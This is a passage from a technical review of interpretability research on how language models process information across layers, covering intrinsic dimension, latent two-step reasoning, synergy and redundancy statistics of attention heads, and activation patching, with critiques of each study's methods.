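A concept's separation often peaks at several depths in the model. Henry divides the curve of separation by layer at the low points between peaks and calls each piece a concept allocation zone. Each concept had 2.20 zones per model on average. For temporal order in Pythia-1.4B, separation peaked at layer 4 and again, more strongly, at layer 12. Looking only for the best layer would have missed the peak at layer 4. Suppressing the concept in either zone reduced its separation there, by 46.5% in the shallow zone and 77.5% in the deep one.

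The number of zones depends partly on the settings of the detector, which accepts peaks that stand out by as little as 0.5% of the maximum separation. The zones are also defined so that together they cover the whole network. In GPT-2-XL, a single zone for causation spans all 48 layers, so it does not narrow the concept down to any part of the network. Henry had predicted that interventions would work best in the middle of a zone, but the results did not support this. The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), adds that the direction representing a concept may still be rotating at the layer where separation peaks, so a direction taken from that layer may differ from the one that later layers receive.

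### The same question in different languages

Another way to look for abstraction is to check which inputs produce similar hidden states. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, drawn from GSM8K and three sets of logic problems. They compared pairs of questions by measuring the cosine similarity between their hidden states at the last position of the prompt.

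When the two questions were translations of each other, similarity rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell near the end. For different questions in the same language, similarity fell and then rose. Both models showed this pattern with all the languages and datasets. Shao and colleagues conclude that early layers turn language into concepts, middle layers reason with the concepts, and late layers turn the result back into language. They also call some of the later reasoning layers idle, because neighboring hidden states there have similarities above 95%.

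The experiment gives good evidence that the middle layers depend less on the language of the input, but it doesn't show that they are reasoning layers. Two translations of a puzzle share their people, objects and numbers as well as their logical structure, so hidden states that encoded only the topic could produce the same curves. A test of structure would need puzzles with the same logical form but different content, as with "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". The "idle" label is also doubtful, since a small change to a hidden state may still be important. In deletion experiments by Nepal and colleagues, a layer at a relative depth of about 0.8 was critical for mathematics in a related Qwen model.

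### Intrinsic dimension

Some researchers look for stages in the overall shape of the hidden states, without labels or matched inputs. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, but these numbers do not vary independently. The intrinsic dimension of the hidden states is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe how they differ. A bent wire, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it, even though each point has three coordinates in space.

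A common way to estimate it, which Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, explain, uses only each point's two nearest neighbors. If the points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number of neighbors within a radius r grows in proportion to r to the power d. When d is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second neighbor is barely farther away than the first. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbor divided by the distance to the first. The probability that μ exceeds some value x is then x to the power −d, which leads to the estimate

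d ≈ 1 / (average of ln μ over all points)

The estimate is about 2 if the second neighbor is typically 65% farther away than the first, and about 20 if it is 5% farther away.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this method that also includes more distant neighbors. The researchers ran 20-token passages from three text collections through five 32-layer models and took the hidden state of the last token. In every model, the dimension rose to a peak across the layers and then fell. The peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT-6.7B, where it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension stayed low in all layers when the words were shuffled, and untrained models had no peak.

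Cheng and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states. Probes for sentence length became less accurate from about the start of the peak. Probes for whether a sentence was well formed or made sense came close to their best accuracy within the peak and mostly stayed there afterwards. In OPT, the peak came later, and so did both changes. This agreement in timing is the best evidence that the rise in dimension is related to abstraction. The probes were small neural networks, the kind that Hewitt and Liang found least selective, but memorizing single words would probably help little in judging a whole sentence.

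Next-token prediction also tended to be better when the peak started earlier. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and prediction error was 0.65 across 15 combinations of five models and three text collections. Cheng and colleagues say that layer ablations are still needed to establish a causal link between dimension and language processing.

Valeriani and colleagues, who studied transformers trained on protein sequences and on images, had instead linked abstraction to the fall in dimension. In the protein models, the dimension peaked at about 20 to 32 in the first third of the network and then dropped to between 5 and 7. Abstract information, such as the class of an image or a distant relationship between proteins, was clearest after the drop. The findings may differ partly because Valeriani and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens, while Cheng and colleagues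 used only the last token's. Zhang and colleagues also use intrinsic dimension to examine whether the middle stage of reasoning on GSM8K is more compact. Researchers have not agreed on whether a high or a low dimension is a sign of abstraction.

More recent work strengthens the link between dimension and meaning in language models. Cheng, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, report that a layer's dimension strongly predicts how well its hidden states explain recordings of human brain activity. Finetuning models to predict brain activity better raised both the dimension and the amount of semantic content. These experiments do not test whether the models need the high-dimensional phase for their own predictions.

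Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, question whether the estimates measure dimension at all. In nearly all neural networks, each layer can stretch distances only up to some fixed factor. Such a function can bend a line or flatten a surface, but it cannot turn a line into a surface. The true dimension should therefore stay the same or fall from layer to layer, yet the estimates rise, including in the three language models they tested. They also show that the usual estimators greatly underestimate high dimensions.

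The argument may be weaker for the last token of a text. Attention brings information from other positions to that token, so its hidden states could become more varied with depth even if the representation of the whole text did not. Either way, the peak is a reproducible change in how hidden states are positioned relative to one another, but treating it as a count of the features a model uses is risky.

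### Intermediate answers in two-step problems

To test whether a model reasons in steps, researchers use problems with a known intermediate answer and check whether that answer appears before the final one. Finding abstract information in the middle layers is not enough to show stepwise reasoning.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied incomplete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. They removed sentences that a model could complete from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because those need only an association. To read a hidden state, they inserted it into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the first step as solved at the layer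 the state came from.

In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, the first answer became readable from the word "Imagine" at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer from the end of the sentence at layer 16.9. In the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, the corresponding layers were 27.1 and 30.7. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the first position to the last, seven layers at a time. They combined this with other readings and found that information passed between the two positions mostly in the middle layers.

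Some details make the order less clear. Depending on the model, the first answer was readable at the first position in only 46 to 75% of the sentences completed correctly. The models may have completed the others in a different way, or the method may have missed the answer. At the last position, the first answer became readable later on average than the final answer in three of the six models, although these averages cover different sets of sentences.

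Models often fail on such sentences even when they know both facts separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes finds the first answer too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, copied it into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue. This back-patching gave the correct answer in 32 to 66% of the failed cases.

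These figures count a case as a success if any combination of source and target layer works. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and nobody knows in advance which one to choose. The result shows that extra passes through some layers can correct many failures. This fits the explanation that the first step happens too late, but it doesn't establish that lateness caused each failure. In two of the six models, the first answer appeared slightly earlier in failed cases than in successful ones.

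Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, extended the idea from facts to instructions. They built 15 two-step tasks and tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task the model sees five examples of words paired with their capitalized opposites and must answer "fast" with "Slow". The examples never show the intermediate answer, "slow".

The first experiment blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward. Blocking it from the first layer leaves the model no way to identify the task, while blocking it only in the last few layers should do no harm. With a cutoff in between, the models often gave an intermediate answer such as "slow". As the cutoff moved to later layers, intermediate answers became rarer and correct final answers more common. Information about the two instructions therefore seems to reach the final position at different layers.

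Yang and colleagues next averaged the final hidden states from many prompts for a two-step task and patched the average into example-free prompts for just one of the steps. They scored the effect from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for the accuracy the model reaches with examples. For the task that turns "fast" into "Slow", patching scored 0.92 on finding opposites and 0.24 on capitalizing. The average across six of the tasks in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66. These scores show that the hidden states carry reusable information about the steps, but not that the steps occupy different depths, because each score comes from whichever layer worked best.

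They then applied the logit lens to see the order in which the model carries out the steps. Intermediate answers ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answers overtook them later. For tasks that change only capitalization, this could mean that the model finds a word in its usual spelling and adjusts it at the end, a step that looks more like preparing the output than reasoning. Tasks such as picking the last country in a list and naming its capital are better evidence of multi-step reasoning, because their intermediate and final answers are different words.

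Yang and colleagues chose tasks with clearly different steps, and they acknowledge that similar steps may be harder to separate. They also tested 69 prompts that were more realistic and had several requirements each. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compliance with formatting requirements rose sharply when the model could attend to them up to layers 17 to 20. Compliance with requirements about tone or what to include rose more gradually.

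### Readable before the model can use it

A probe may find an answer in a hidden state before the model can turn it into output. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured this gap with short Python programs whose result is a single digit. A program might start with x = 1 and add 2 three times, giving 7. They trained a linear probe at every layer to read the result from the final hidden state. They also inserted the same state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer.

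In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe found the correct answer an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the model could decode it. Across 16 models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the depth. A researcher who relied on the probe alone to find where the model can use the answer would therefore pick a layer that is much too early.

The size of the gap depends on several choices. Chen and colleagues define its end as the first layer where both readings are correct, so it can never be negative. The probe was correct at least as early as the model's own decoding in 74.2% of the programs. A probe could also output the right digit early by luck, though the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct readings at two or three layers in a row. The largest uncertainty comes from removing the code. In a normal run, the later layers can still attend to the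 code, and they may be able to use a hidden state that they cannot decode without it.

Two further experiments tested whether the gap corresponds to a real change. In the first, Chen and colleagues moved hidden states into a neutral prompt and let the model choose any token. Depending on the type of program, the model gave the correct answer in 3 to 18% of cases with states from just before the end of the gap, and in 20 to 44% with states from its end. The second experiment looked at programs where the answer became readable but the model never decoded it. Inserting the first readable state into the last few layers produced the correct answer in 22 to 38% of these cases. Some of the early states were evidently usable, but the model's own processing did not produce the answer from them.

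The model failed at different points on different types of problem. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of arithmetic steps from two to four, the share of programs in which the model reached a usable correct answer and then lost it grew from 25.4% to 47.5%. With nested function calls, the more common failure was that the answer never became usable. The late layers can therefore complete or spoil an answer as well as pass on a finished one.

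In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on programs written as loops than on equivalent programs with every step written out. Copying the outputs of the MLPs in layers 25 and 26 from a loop run into the matching written-out run closed 82.6% of the gap in the score of the correct answer but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. These MLPs therefore account for much of the difference in score but few of the errors.

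Information can also be usable when the standard methods fail to read it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an experiment by Nadaf with function vectors, which are sums of attention-head outputs that make a model perform a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though the logit lens, a trained variant of it, and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer.

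## Statistics of attention-head activity during generation

For each token a model generates, every attention head adds a vector to the residual stream. The length of this vector is a rough measure of how active the head is. Researchers can record it for all heads while the model writes an answer, then calculate how the activity of one head relates to that of another. Two groups have concluded from such statistics that the middle layers combine information, while the outer layers mostly pass it on. Their method comes from neuroscience and distinguishes synergy from redundancy.

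### Synergy and redundancy in bits

The mutual information I(Y; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) introduced partial information decomposition, which divides up the information that several sources provide about a target. Redundant information is available from either of two sources, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together:

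I(Y; X1) = redundancy + unique information in X1

I(Y; X2) = redundancy + unique information in X2

I(Y; X1, X2) = redundancy + both unique parts + synergy

Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and Y = X1 XOR X2, so that Y is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one toss leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither toss alone provides any information about Y, but together they provide one full bit. If no part of this information can be negative, all of it must be synergy. Telling whether two words in a sequence match is similar, since it requires knowing both words. Synergy is therefore a plausible sign of relational processing.

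Three equations usually don't determine four unknowns, so researchers need an additional rule. A common one, the minimum-mutual-information rule, sets redundancy to the smaller of I(Y; X1) and I(Y; X2). Synergy then equals the joint information minus the larger of the two.

The rule goes wrong when Y is the pair of tosses, Y = (X1, X2). Each source provides one bit and together they provide two, so the natural answer is one unique bit each. The rule instead gives one bit of redundancy, no unique information and one bit of synergy, even though the tosses share nothing and Y doesn't combine them. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) describes this "two-bit copy problem" for the original redundancy measure, which compares how much information the sources provide without checking whether it is the same information.

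*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that the minimum-mutual-information rule always gives the largest redundancy and synergy possible without making any part negative. For XOR, all decompositions without negative parts agree. For Y = X1 AND X2, which is 1 only if both tosses are 1, redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits and synergy from 0.189 to 0.5 bits, and the rule gives the maximum of both. Synergy minus redundancy is 0.189 bits under any rule, so the results of a study that used only this difference would not depend on the choice of rule.

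### Information that persists between tokens

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) extended the method to systems that change over time. The sources are the current states of two components, and the targets are their next states. Each of the four kinds of information can stay the same kind or become one of the other three, which gives 16 possibilities. For example, information unique to one component becomes redundant when the other component copies it.

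The studies of language models use two of the 16 terms, persistent redundancy and persistent synergy. Persistent redundancy is information that either component provides now about what either will do next. Under the minimum-mutual-information rule, it equals the smallest of the four mutual information values between each component's current state and each component's next state. Two heads therefore have high persistent redundancy if their activity rises and falls together and is predictable from one token to the next. Persistent synergy is information found only in the joint state of the two components, both now and at the next step.

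Here the copy problem gets worse. Take two independent bits that never change. Each predicts its own future perfectly and provides nothing about the other's, so the total is two bits and the components combine nothing. Persistent synergy has the formula

T(both) − T(first) − T(second) + T(shared)

where T is the information about the joint future, minus the information about each bit's future, plus the redundancy between the two futures. The first term is T(both) = 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, in which the final 1 is the false redundancy from the copy problem. T(first) and T(second) are both 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. For T(shared), each amount is the smaller of what the two bits provide, which gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The result is two bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy, with negative values elsewhere among the 16 parts to balance the total.

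A rule that assigned no redundancy to independent bits would give zero persistent synergy in this example, so the difference between the two scores now depends on the choice of rule. More generally, if two heads are independent, their persistent synergy under the minimum-mutual-information rule is twice the self-predictability of the less predictable head, so they can score high just because each one's activity is steady from token to token.

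### The synergistic core

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) gave several models 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing dialogues that show empathy. They recorded the length (L2 norm) of every attention head's output vector at each of the 100 tokens a model generated per prompt. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead recorded the outputs of its experts, which are separate parts of the model's MLPs, only some of which run for a given token.

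They calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged each head's values over all its partners. They ranked the heads on both averages and subtracted one rank from the other. Their methods section gives the redundancy formula from 2010, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say the study used the minimum-mutual-information rule. Rosas is an author of both papers. Both the formula and the rule fail on the copy problem.

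The average rank per layer followed an inverted U in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with the most synergistic heads or experts in the middle layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call these layers a synergistic core. Some of these researchers had earlier found a similar arrangement in the human brain, where redundancy dominates in sensory and motor areas and synergy in areas associated with complex thought. But ranks only give the order within a model, so they don't show whether the middle layers are slightly more synergistic than the others or many times more.

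The inverted U is absent from the earliest saved copies of Pythia-1B and emerges gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. But training also changes much else about a model, possibly including how steady each head's activity is from token to token.

They also tested whether synergistic heads matter more to the output. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than disabling them in random order. In another test, they added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads, the 25% most redundant heads, or a random selection. Accuracy on MATH fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones. They had expected this, because redundant information is also available elsewhere in the model.

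In a final experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its attention heads. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher MATH scores than training a random half or the redundant half, by about 1.4 and 5.0 times the typical spread between repeated runs, respectively. With five runs per condition, this is unlikely to be luck, but even a gap of five times the spread can be small in percentage points if the runs barely vary. Supervised finetuning on worked solutions showed no significant difference. They attribute this to supervised training encouraging memorization, which they suggest can happen anywhere in the network.

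They also suggest that engineers can delete so many middle layers without much harm because the benchmarks in the layer-deletion studies may not require much integration of information. The sharp losses on GSM8K fit this explanation. But their statistics don't cover MLPs in most of the models, and when Nepal and colleagues removed a critical middle layer from Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP accounted for most of the damage.

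### Composing and preserving heads

Zhang and colleagues use the same two quantities to locate reasoning on GSM8K. They call persistent synergy a composition score and persistent redundancy a preservation score, and define a head's orientation as its composition score minus its preservation score. They estimate both scores from correlations alone, assuming that the recorded lengths jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. They repeat the analysis with whole layers instead of heads, using the length of either the MLP's contribution or the layer's full contribution a(l) + m(l).

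In Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhang and colleagues' main model, composing heads were concentrated in the middle layers and preserving heads in the early and late ones. This pattern was usually sharper when the layer-level analysis included attention as well as the MLPs, which they take as a sign that the two work together.

The other models varied considerably. In Qwen3-4B, the composing region lay between the early and middle layers, and in Qwen3-14B it covered a similar but wider range. In Llama-3.1-8B, composing and preserving heads alternated across the intermediate layers. Gemma3-12B had a broad, noisy region without a clear boundary.

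Zhang and colleagues conclude that composition is always concentrated away from the outermost layers, though its exact location differs. This is a weak prediction, because almost any location between the first and last few layers would satisfy it. The alternation in Llama also fits poorly with a single contiguous stage. Zhang and colleagues explain the early region in Qwen3-4B by saying that a smaller model has fewer layers and has to start sooner, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers.

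The localization is based on ten GSM8K questions. Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads form more than 660,000 pairs, but the data for all of them come from the same ten solutions. This sample is too small to distinguish mathematical reasoning from the general style of worked answers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar curve using more varied prompts, including grammar correction and creative writing. Their result makes it less likely that the curve's shape depends on these ten questions or is specific to reasoning.

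A larger problem is that both studies reduce each head to a single number per token. A head in Qwen3-8B outputs a vector of 128 numbers, and the vector's length leaves out its direction, which carries most of the content. If a head copies information about "cat" at one token and about "dog" at the next, and the two vectors are equally long, its recorded activity doesn't change. The same would be true of a head that marked a sequence as ABBA in one case and ABAB in another. Synergy between two such series means that the activity levels of two heads jointly predict their later activity levels, not that the heads combine two pieces of information into a third. Symbol abstraction heads may represent a token's role in a pattern, and studying them requires examining the vectors themselves. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification and suggest measures that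 take direction into account.

The scores also relate activity at one token to activity at the next, whereas the proposed stages follow one another through the layers. Each score averages over a head's partners at every depth, so a middle-layer head could have a high composition score because of its statistical relation to heads in the last layer. The inverted U therefore doesn't test whether the middle layers build something new from what the early layers have prepared.

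### The claims of the first version

The paper by Zhang and colleagues first appeared as *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* and made much stronger claims. That version called the two kinds of head "abstract" and "memory" heads, and described the abstract heads as a synergistic core remarkably similar to the human brain. It placed this core in layers 11 to 23 of Qwen3-8B-Base. The method is nearly the same as that of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is a replication on other data but does not rule out errors in the method.

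The first version also reported a "physical phase transition" on the ARC science questions. In a plot, the two kinds of heads were mixed together on the easier questions and formed separate clusters on the harder ones. A phase transition is an abrupt change at a point on a continuous scale, as when water freezes. Comparing two levels of difficulty can't show where the heads separate or whether they separate abruptly.

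The paper also claimed that the middle layers consume the most energy, like the brain regions that use the most glucose. It calculated this energy from how much a layer changes the length and direction of the hidden state. But the model's layers are built similarly, so each performs about the same amount of arithmetic per token, however much it changes the hidden state. The formula therefore measures change in the hidden state, not energy use.

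The current version, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, adds direct tests of abstract rules and more interventions. It keeps the network diagrams that had supported the comparison with the brain, but no longer uses them as its main evidence, because they depend on choices made in constructing the graph.

### Rules in the middle layers

The added tests measure the vectors themselves, which makes them better suited to studying abstraction. Zhang and colleagues first estimated the intrinsic dimension of hidden states from 50 GSM8K questions, using up to 30 generated tokens from each. They based the estimate on each state's distances to its 20 nearest neighbors. The estimated dimension was lower in intermediate layers than in the outer ones, and they interpret this as the model compressing details of wording.

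Cheng and colleagues reported a peak over a roughly similar range and linked it to abstraction. The two results come from different models and kinds of data, so they don't directly contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues took one state from each passage of general text. When 30 states come from the same solution, many of a state's nearest neighbors may also come from that solution, so the estimate may reflect how states change within one problem more than how the model represents different problems. Running both kinds of text through the same model with the same estimator would show whether the dip is specific to reasoning.

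The next test used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", built from two vocabularies with no words in common. Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden states of the two sets with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each sequence is to the others in its vocabulary, then compares the two patterns of similarity. The alignment is high if the ABBA sequences are close together and far from the ABAB ones in both vocabularies.

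Alignment rose in the intermediate layers. Shared words can't explain this, but sequence length might explain part of it. Three of the six rules in the test (ABA, ABB and AAB) have three tokens, and the other three have four. A model that represented only the position of the last token would separate short sequences from long ones the same way in both vocabularies.

The probes avoid this problem by using six rules of equal length: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. Each input contains two complete examples of a rule and the first three tokens of a third. For each layer, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the layer's contribution in one vocabulary and tested it in the other, then swapped the vocabularies. The probes recovered the rule best from interior layers. A second set of probes, trained to identify the last visible word, didn't follow the same pattern.

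The switch of vocabulary makes this a stronger test than most of the probes described earlier. But the three visible tokens of the last example narrow the six possible rules to two. AAB leaves AABA or AABB, ABA leaves ABAA or ABAB, and ABB leaves ABBA or ABBB. A probe that detects only this three-token pattern would therefore be right 50% of the time by picking one of the two remaining rules at random, compared with 17% for picking at random from all six.

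An accuracy of 50% would therefore be evidence of some relational information, because the probe has to detect whether the last token repeats an earlier one. Only accuracy above 50% can show that the model inferred the rule from the two examples. A cleaner test would require the probe to distinguish two rules with the same beginning, such as ABBA and ABBB, so that the visible tokens of the last example do not reveal which rule applies.

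The comparison with the word probes is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues reduced the data for the word probes to at most 200 dimensions and trained and tested those probes within a single vocabulary, but did neither for the rule probes. Both sets of probes read only what a layer adds to the residual stream, so low accuracy for words in a middle layer may just mean that an earlier layer already added that information.

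### Four interventions on layers

Zhang and colleagues tested in four ways whether later layers depend on the middle ones. The first skips a layer throughout. The second skips it only while the model reads the question and restores it for the answer, so that any effect on the answer comes from what the layer contributed while reading. The third leaves every layer in place but subtracts one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, then recomputes only that layer. The fourth makes the same subtraction but measures its effect only at token positions after a chosen point. In each case they measured how far the later layer's contribution changed, relative to its normal size:

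disturbance = length of (normal contribution − altered contribution) / length of normal contribution

In all five models, changes to interior layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The sensitive range was narrow in Qwen3-4B, wider in Qwen3-14B, and more irregular in Gemma3-12B. Skipping a layer only while the model processed the question also affected the answer, so the model keeps using some of these layers' output over many tokens.

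*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured a similar quantity and found that layers in the first half of the network have most of the influence on later layers. The two studies agree that the last layers have little influence of this kind, though these layers also have few others above them to influence. The weak effect of the first layers is harder to reconcile with earlier results, since deleting the first layer ruined every model that Lad and colleagues tested. The effect may appear weak because the first two interventions average a layer's contribution over all tokens before comparing it, so opposite changes at different tokens can cancel out.

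These experiments show more than the head statistics do because they change the computation. But they measure only how much later layers change, not which information those layers have lost. Subtracting a large contribution usually disturbs later layers more than subtracting a small one, whatever the contribution contains. None of the four interventions compares mathematical text with ordinary text, so the results could describe how the models process language in general.

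### Removing heads, and layer-matched controls

Zhang and colleagues tested the orientation score by removing increasing numbers of heads and measuring accuracy on GSM8K. They removed the most composing heads first, the most preserving heads first, or heads at random, and left the first and last layers alone. Removing composing heads first reduced accuracy faster than removing preserving heads first in every model, and usually faster than random removal.

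The first version described a performance drop of "up to 400 percent", which can't refer to accuracy because accuracy can fall by at most 100%. The new curves are easier to interpret and show that the score picks out heads that matter. It remains unclear whether these heads matter because they compose.

Most of the composing heads are in the middle layers and most of the preserving heads are in the outer layers, so the experiment also compares removing middle-layer heads with removing outer-layer heads. It would give the same result if middle-layer heads were more important to mathematics for some other reason, such as carrying numbers to the MLPs that calculate with them. In that case, any score that was highest in the middle layers would appear to predict importance.

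Removing heads at random doesn't solve the problem, because it spreads the loss roughly evenly across all layers. Suppose 64 composing heads are spread evenly over four layers of 32 heads each. Removing them takes half the heads from each of those layers. Removing 64 heads at random from 34 layers takes only about two per layer, and the remaining heads may be able to compensate.

A layer-matched control would compare heads within the same layer. For example, researchers could remove the eight most composing heads from each of ten middle layers in one run, the eight most preserving heads from each in a second, and eight random heads from each in a third. If accuracy still fell most without the composing heads, the score would reflect what a head does as well as where it is. If the three results were about equal, being in the middle layers would explain the original finding. The groups should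 also have output vectors of similar length, since removing a head with longer outputs takes more out of the residual stream.

The ablation, noise and reinforcement-learning experiments of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues need the same control. Their synergistic heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, so training those heads may work better because the middle layers are a good place to make changes. *From Growing to Looping* found that the middle was usually the best place to add repeated computation, without selecting any heads for synergy.

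Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a natural version of the control. Its composing and preserving heads alternate across the intermediate layers, so composing is less closely tied to being in the middle than it is in the Qwen models. The faster decline in Llama is therefore somewhat better evidence for the score, but deletion experiments on the same model have shown that neighboring layers can still differ in importance.

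### The defense of information decomposition

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that researchers should use information decomposition to make claims about emergence precise. People often say that a model is more than the sum of its parts without specifying what would count against the claim. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behavior is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They agree that simpler measures of dependence are often useful, but many mix synergy with redundancy and so can't distinguish cooperation between components from duplication.

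They accept that the theory doesn't determine the choice of components, target, time step or redundancy rule, and that these choices limit any claim. They point out that the synergistic core pattern appears for both heads and experts. They also note that the statistics cover only pairs and so can't detect synergy among three or more heads.

Their defense of the minimum-mutual-information rule is more limited. They write that it is the standard choice for Gaussian variables and an upper bound on redundancy in other cases. They acknowledge that it can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources, and they distinguish between redundancy due to correlated sources and redundancy due to how the target depends on them. This distinction makes sense for AND, where a 0 from either coin guarantees a result of 0, but it is less convincing for the copy problem, where the target keeps the two bits separate.

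Riedl and Rosas also recommend that a study report how its estimates compare with a suitable null model and correct them for bias, because synergy is calculated by subtracting several estimated quantities, and their errors add up. The study should first check that its method gives the right answers on known cases, including XOR and the copy problem. It should also use a second redundancy rule that can disagree with the first, and check that the result doesn't come from autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its own recent past.

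For a time series, the null model would shuffle blocks of time in one head's record relative to the other's. This keeps most of each head's steadiness but breaks the relation between them. If two heads were steady but independent, their persistent synergy would stay high after the shuffle, showing that it doesn't come from interaction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare trained models with untrained ones, which tests the role of the architecture, but they report no shuffled comparison and no second rule. Zhang and colleagues' estimation procedure includes neither.

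The proposed definition of emergence requires information about an outcome that matters to the task, such as the correct answer to a problem, but both studies decompose information about the heads' own activity at the next token. Noise and ablation experiments connect the heads to the answer, but they don't show that the heads affect it synergistically. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in observed data is not the same as synergy under intervention.

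*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures interventional synergy directly. It tests all 1,024 combinations of ten GPT-2 heads and calculates which pairs contribute more together than separately. These heads help complete sentences in which one of two names is repeated and the model should supply the other. The strongest synergy was between heads that continue repeated sequences and heads that suppress the repeated name. Three heads had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed through pairs. Two of these are in layers 9 and 10, near the top of the network, so this kind of synergy is not confined to the middle layers. However, the ten heads came from an already known circuit, so the results don't show how synergy varies with depth across the whole model. Testing every combination also becomes impossible for more than a few dozen heads.

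## Tracing attention heads on symbolic rule tasks

The length of a head's output reveals little about its content. A more direct test is to copy the output from one prompt into another and see how the answer changes. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used this form of activation patching to follow an abstract rule through Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. (Yang, Li and colleagues, who built the two-step tasks, are a different group.) They report that three types of head solve the task in sequence, and that heads in the early layers already represent relations between tokens.

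### One token in two roles

Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule, either ABA or ABB, and the first two tokens of a third example, which the model has to complete. The tokens are random fragments such as "iac" and "ilege", separated by a caret (^), and the examples share no fragments. Llama completed 95% of the prompts correctly, whereas picking one of the third example's two fragments at random would give 50%. Because the fragments are arbitrary, associations between particular words can't explain this result. Psychologists have tested seven-month-old infants on the same kind of rule for that reason.

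To find the heads that represent the rule, Yang and colleagues compared prompts like these:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | To complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| ABA, last pair swapped | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The correct answer to both the ABA and ABB prompts is "ks", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Suppose we copy a head's output from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the head represents the answer token, nothing should change, because the token is the same. If it represents the role, the model should shift toward "ixe", which plays the role of B in the ABA prompt. The swapped prompt follows the same rule as the ABA prompt, but its answer is "ixe", so copying a head's output from it into the ABA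 run should affect the model's prediction only if the head represents the token.

The patching score measures how far the answer moves:

score = (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") with the patch − (logit of "ixe" − logit of "ks") without it

A logit is the output layer's score for a token. A patching score of 1 means that the patch multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 2.7. The strongest single heads scored between roughly 0.5 and 1.2, so patching one of them shifts the odds noticeably but will often leave the answer unchanged.

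### From tokens to roles and back

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can access, then copies value vectors, mostly from the positions that match best.

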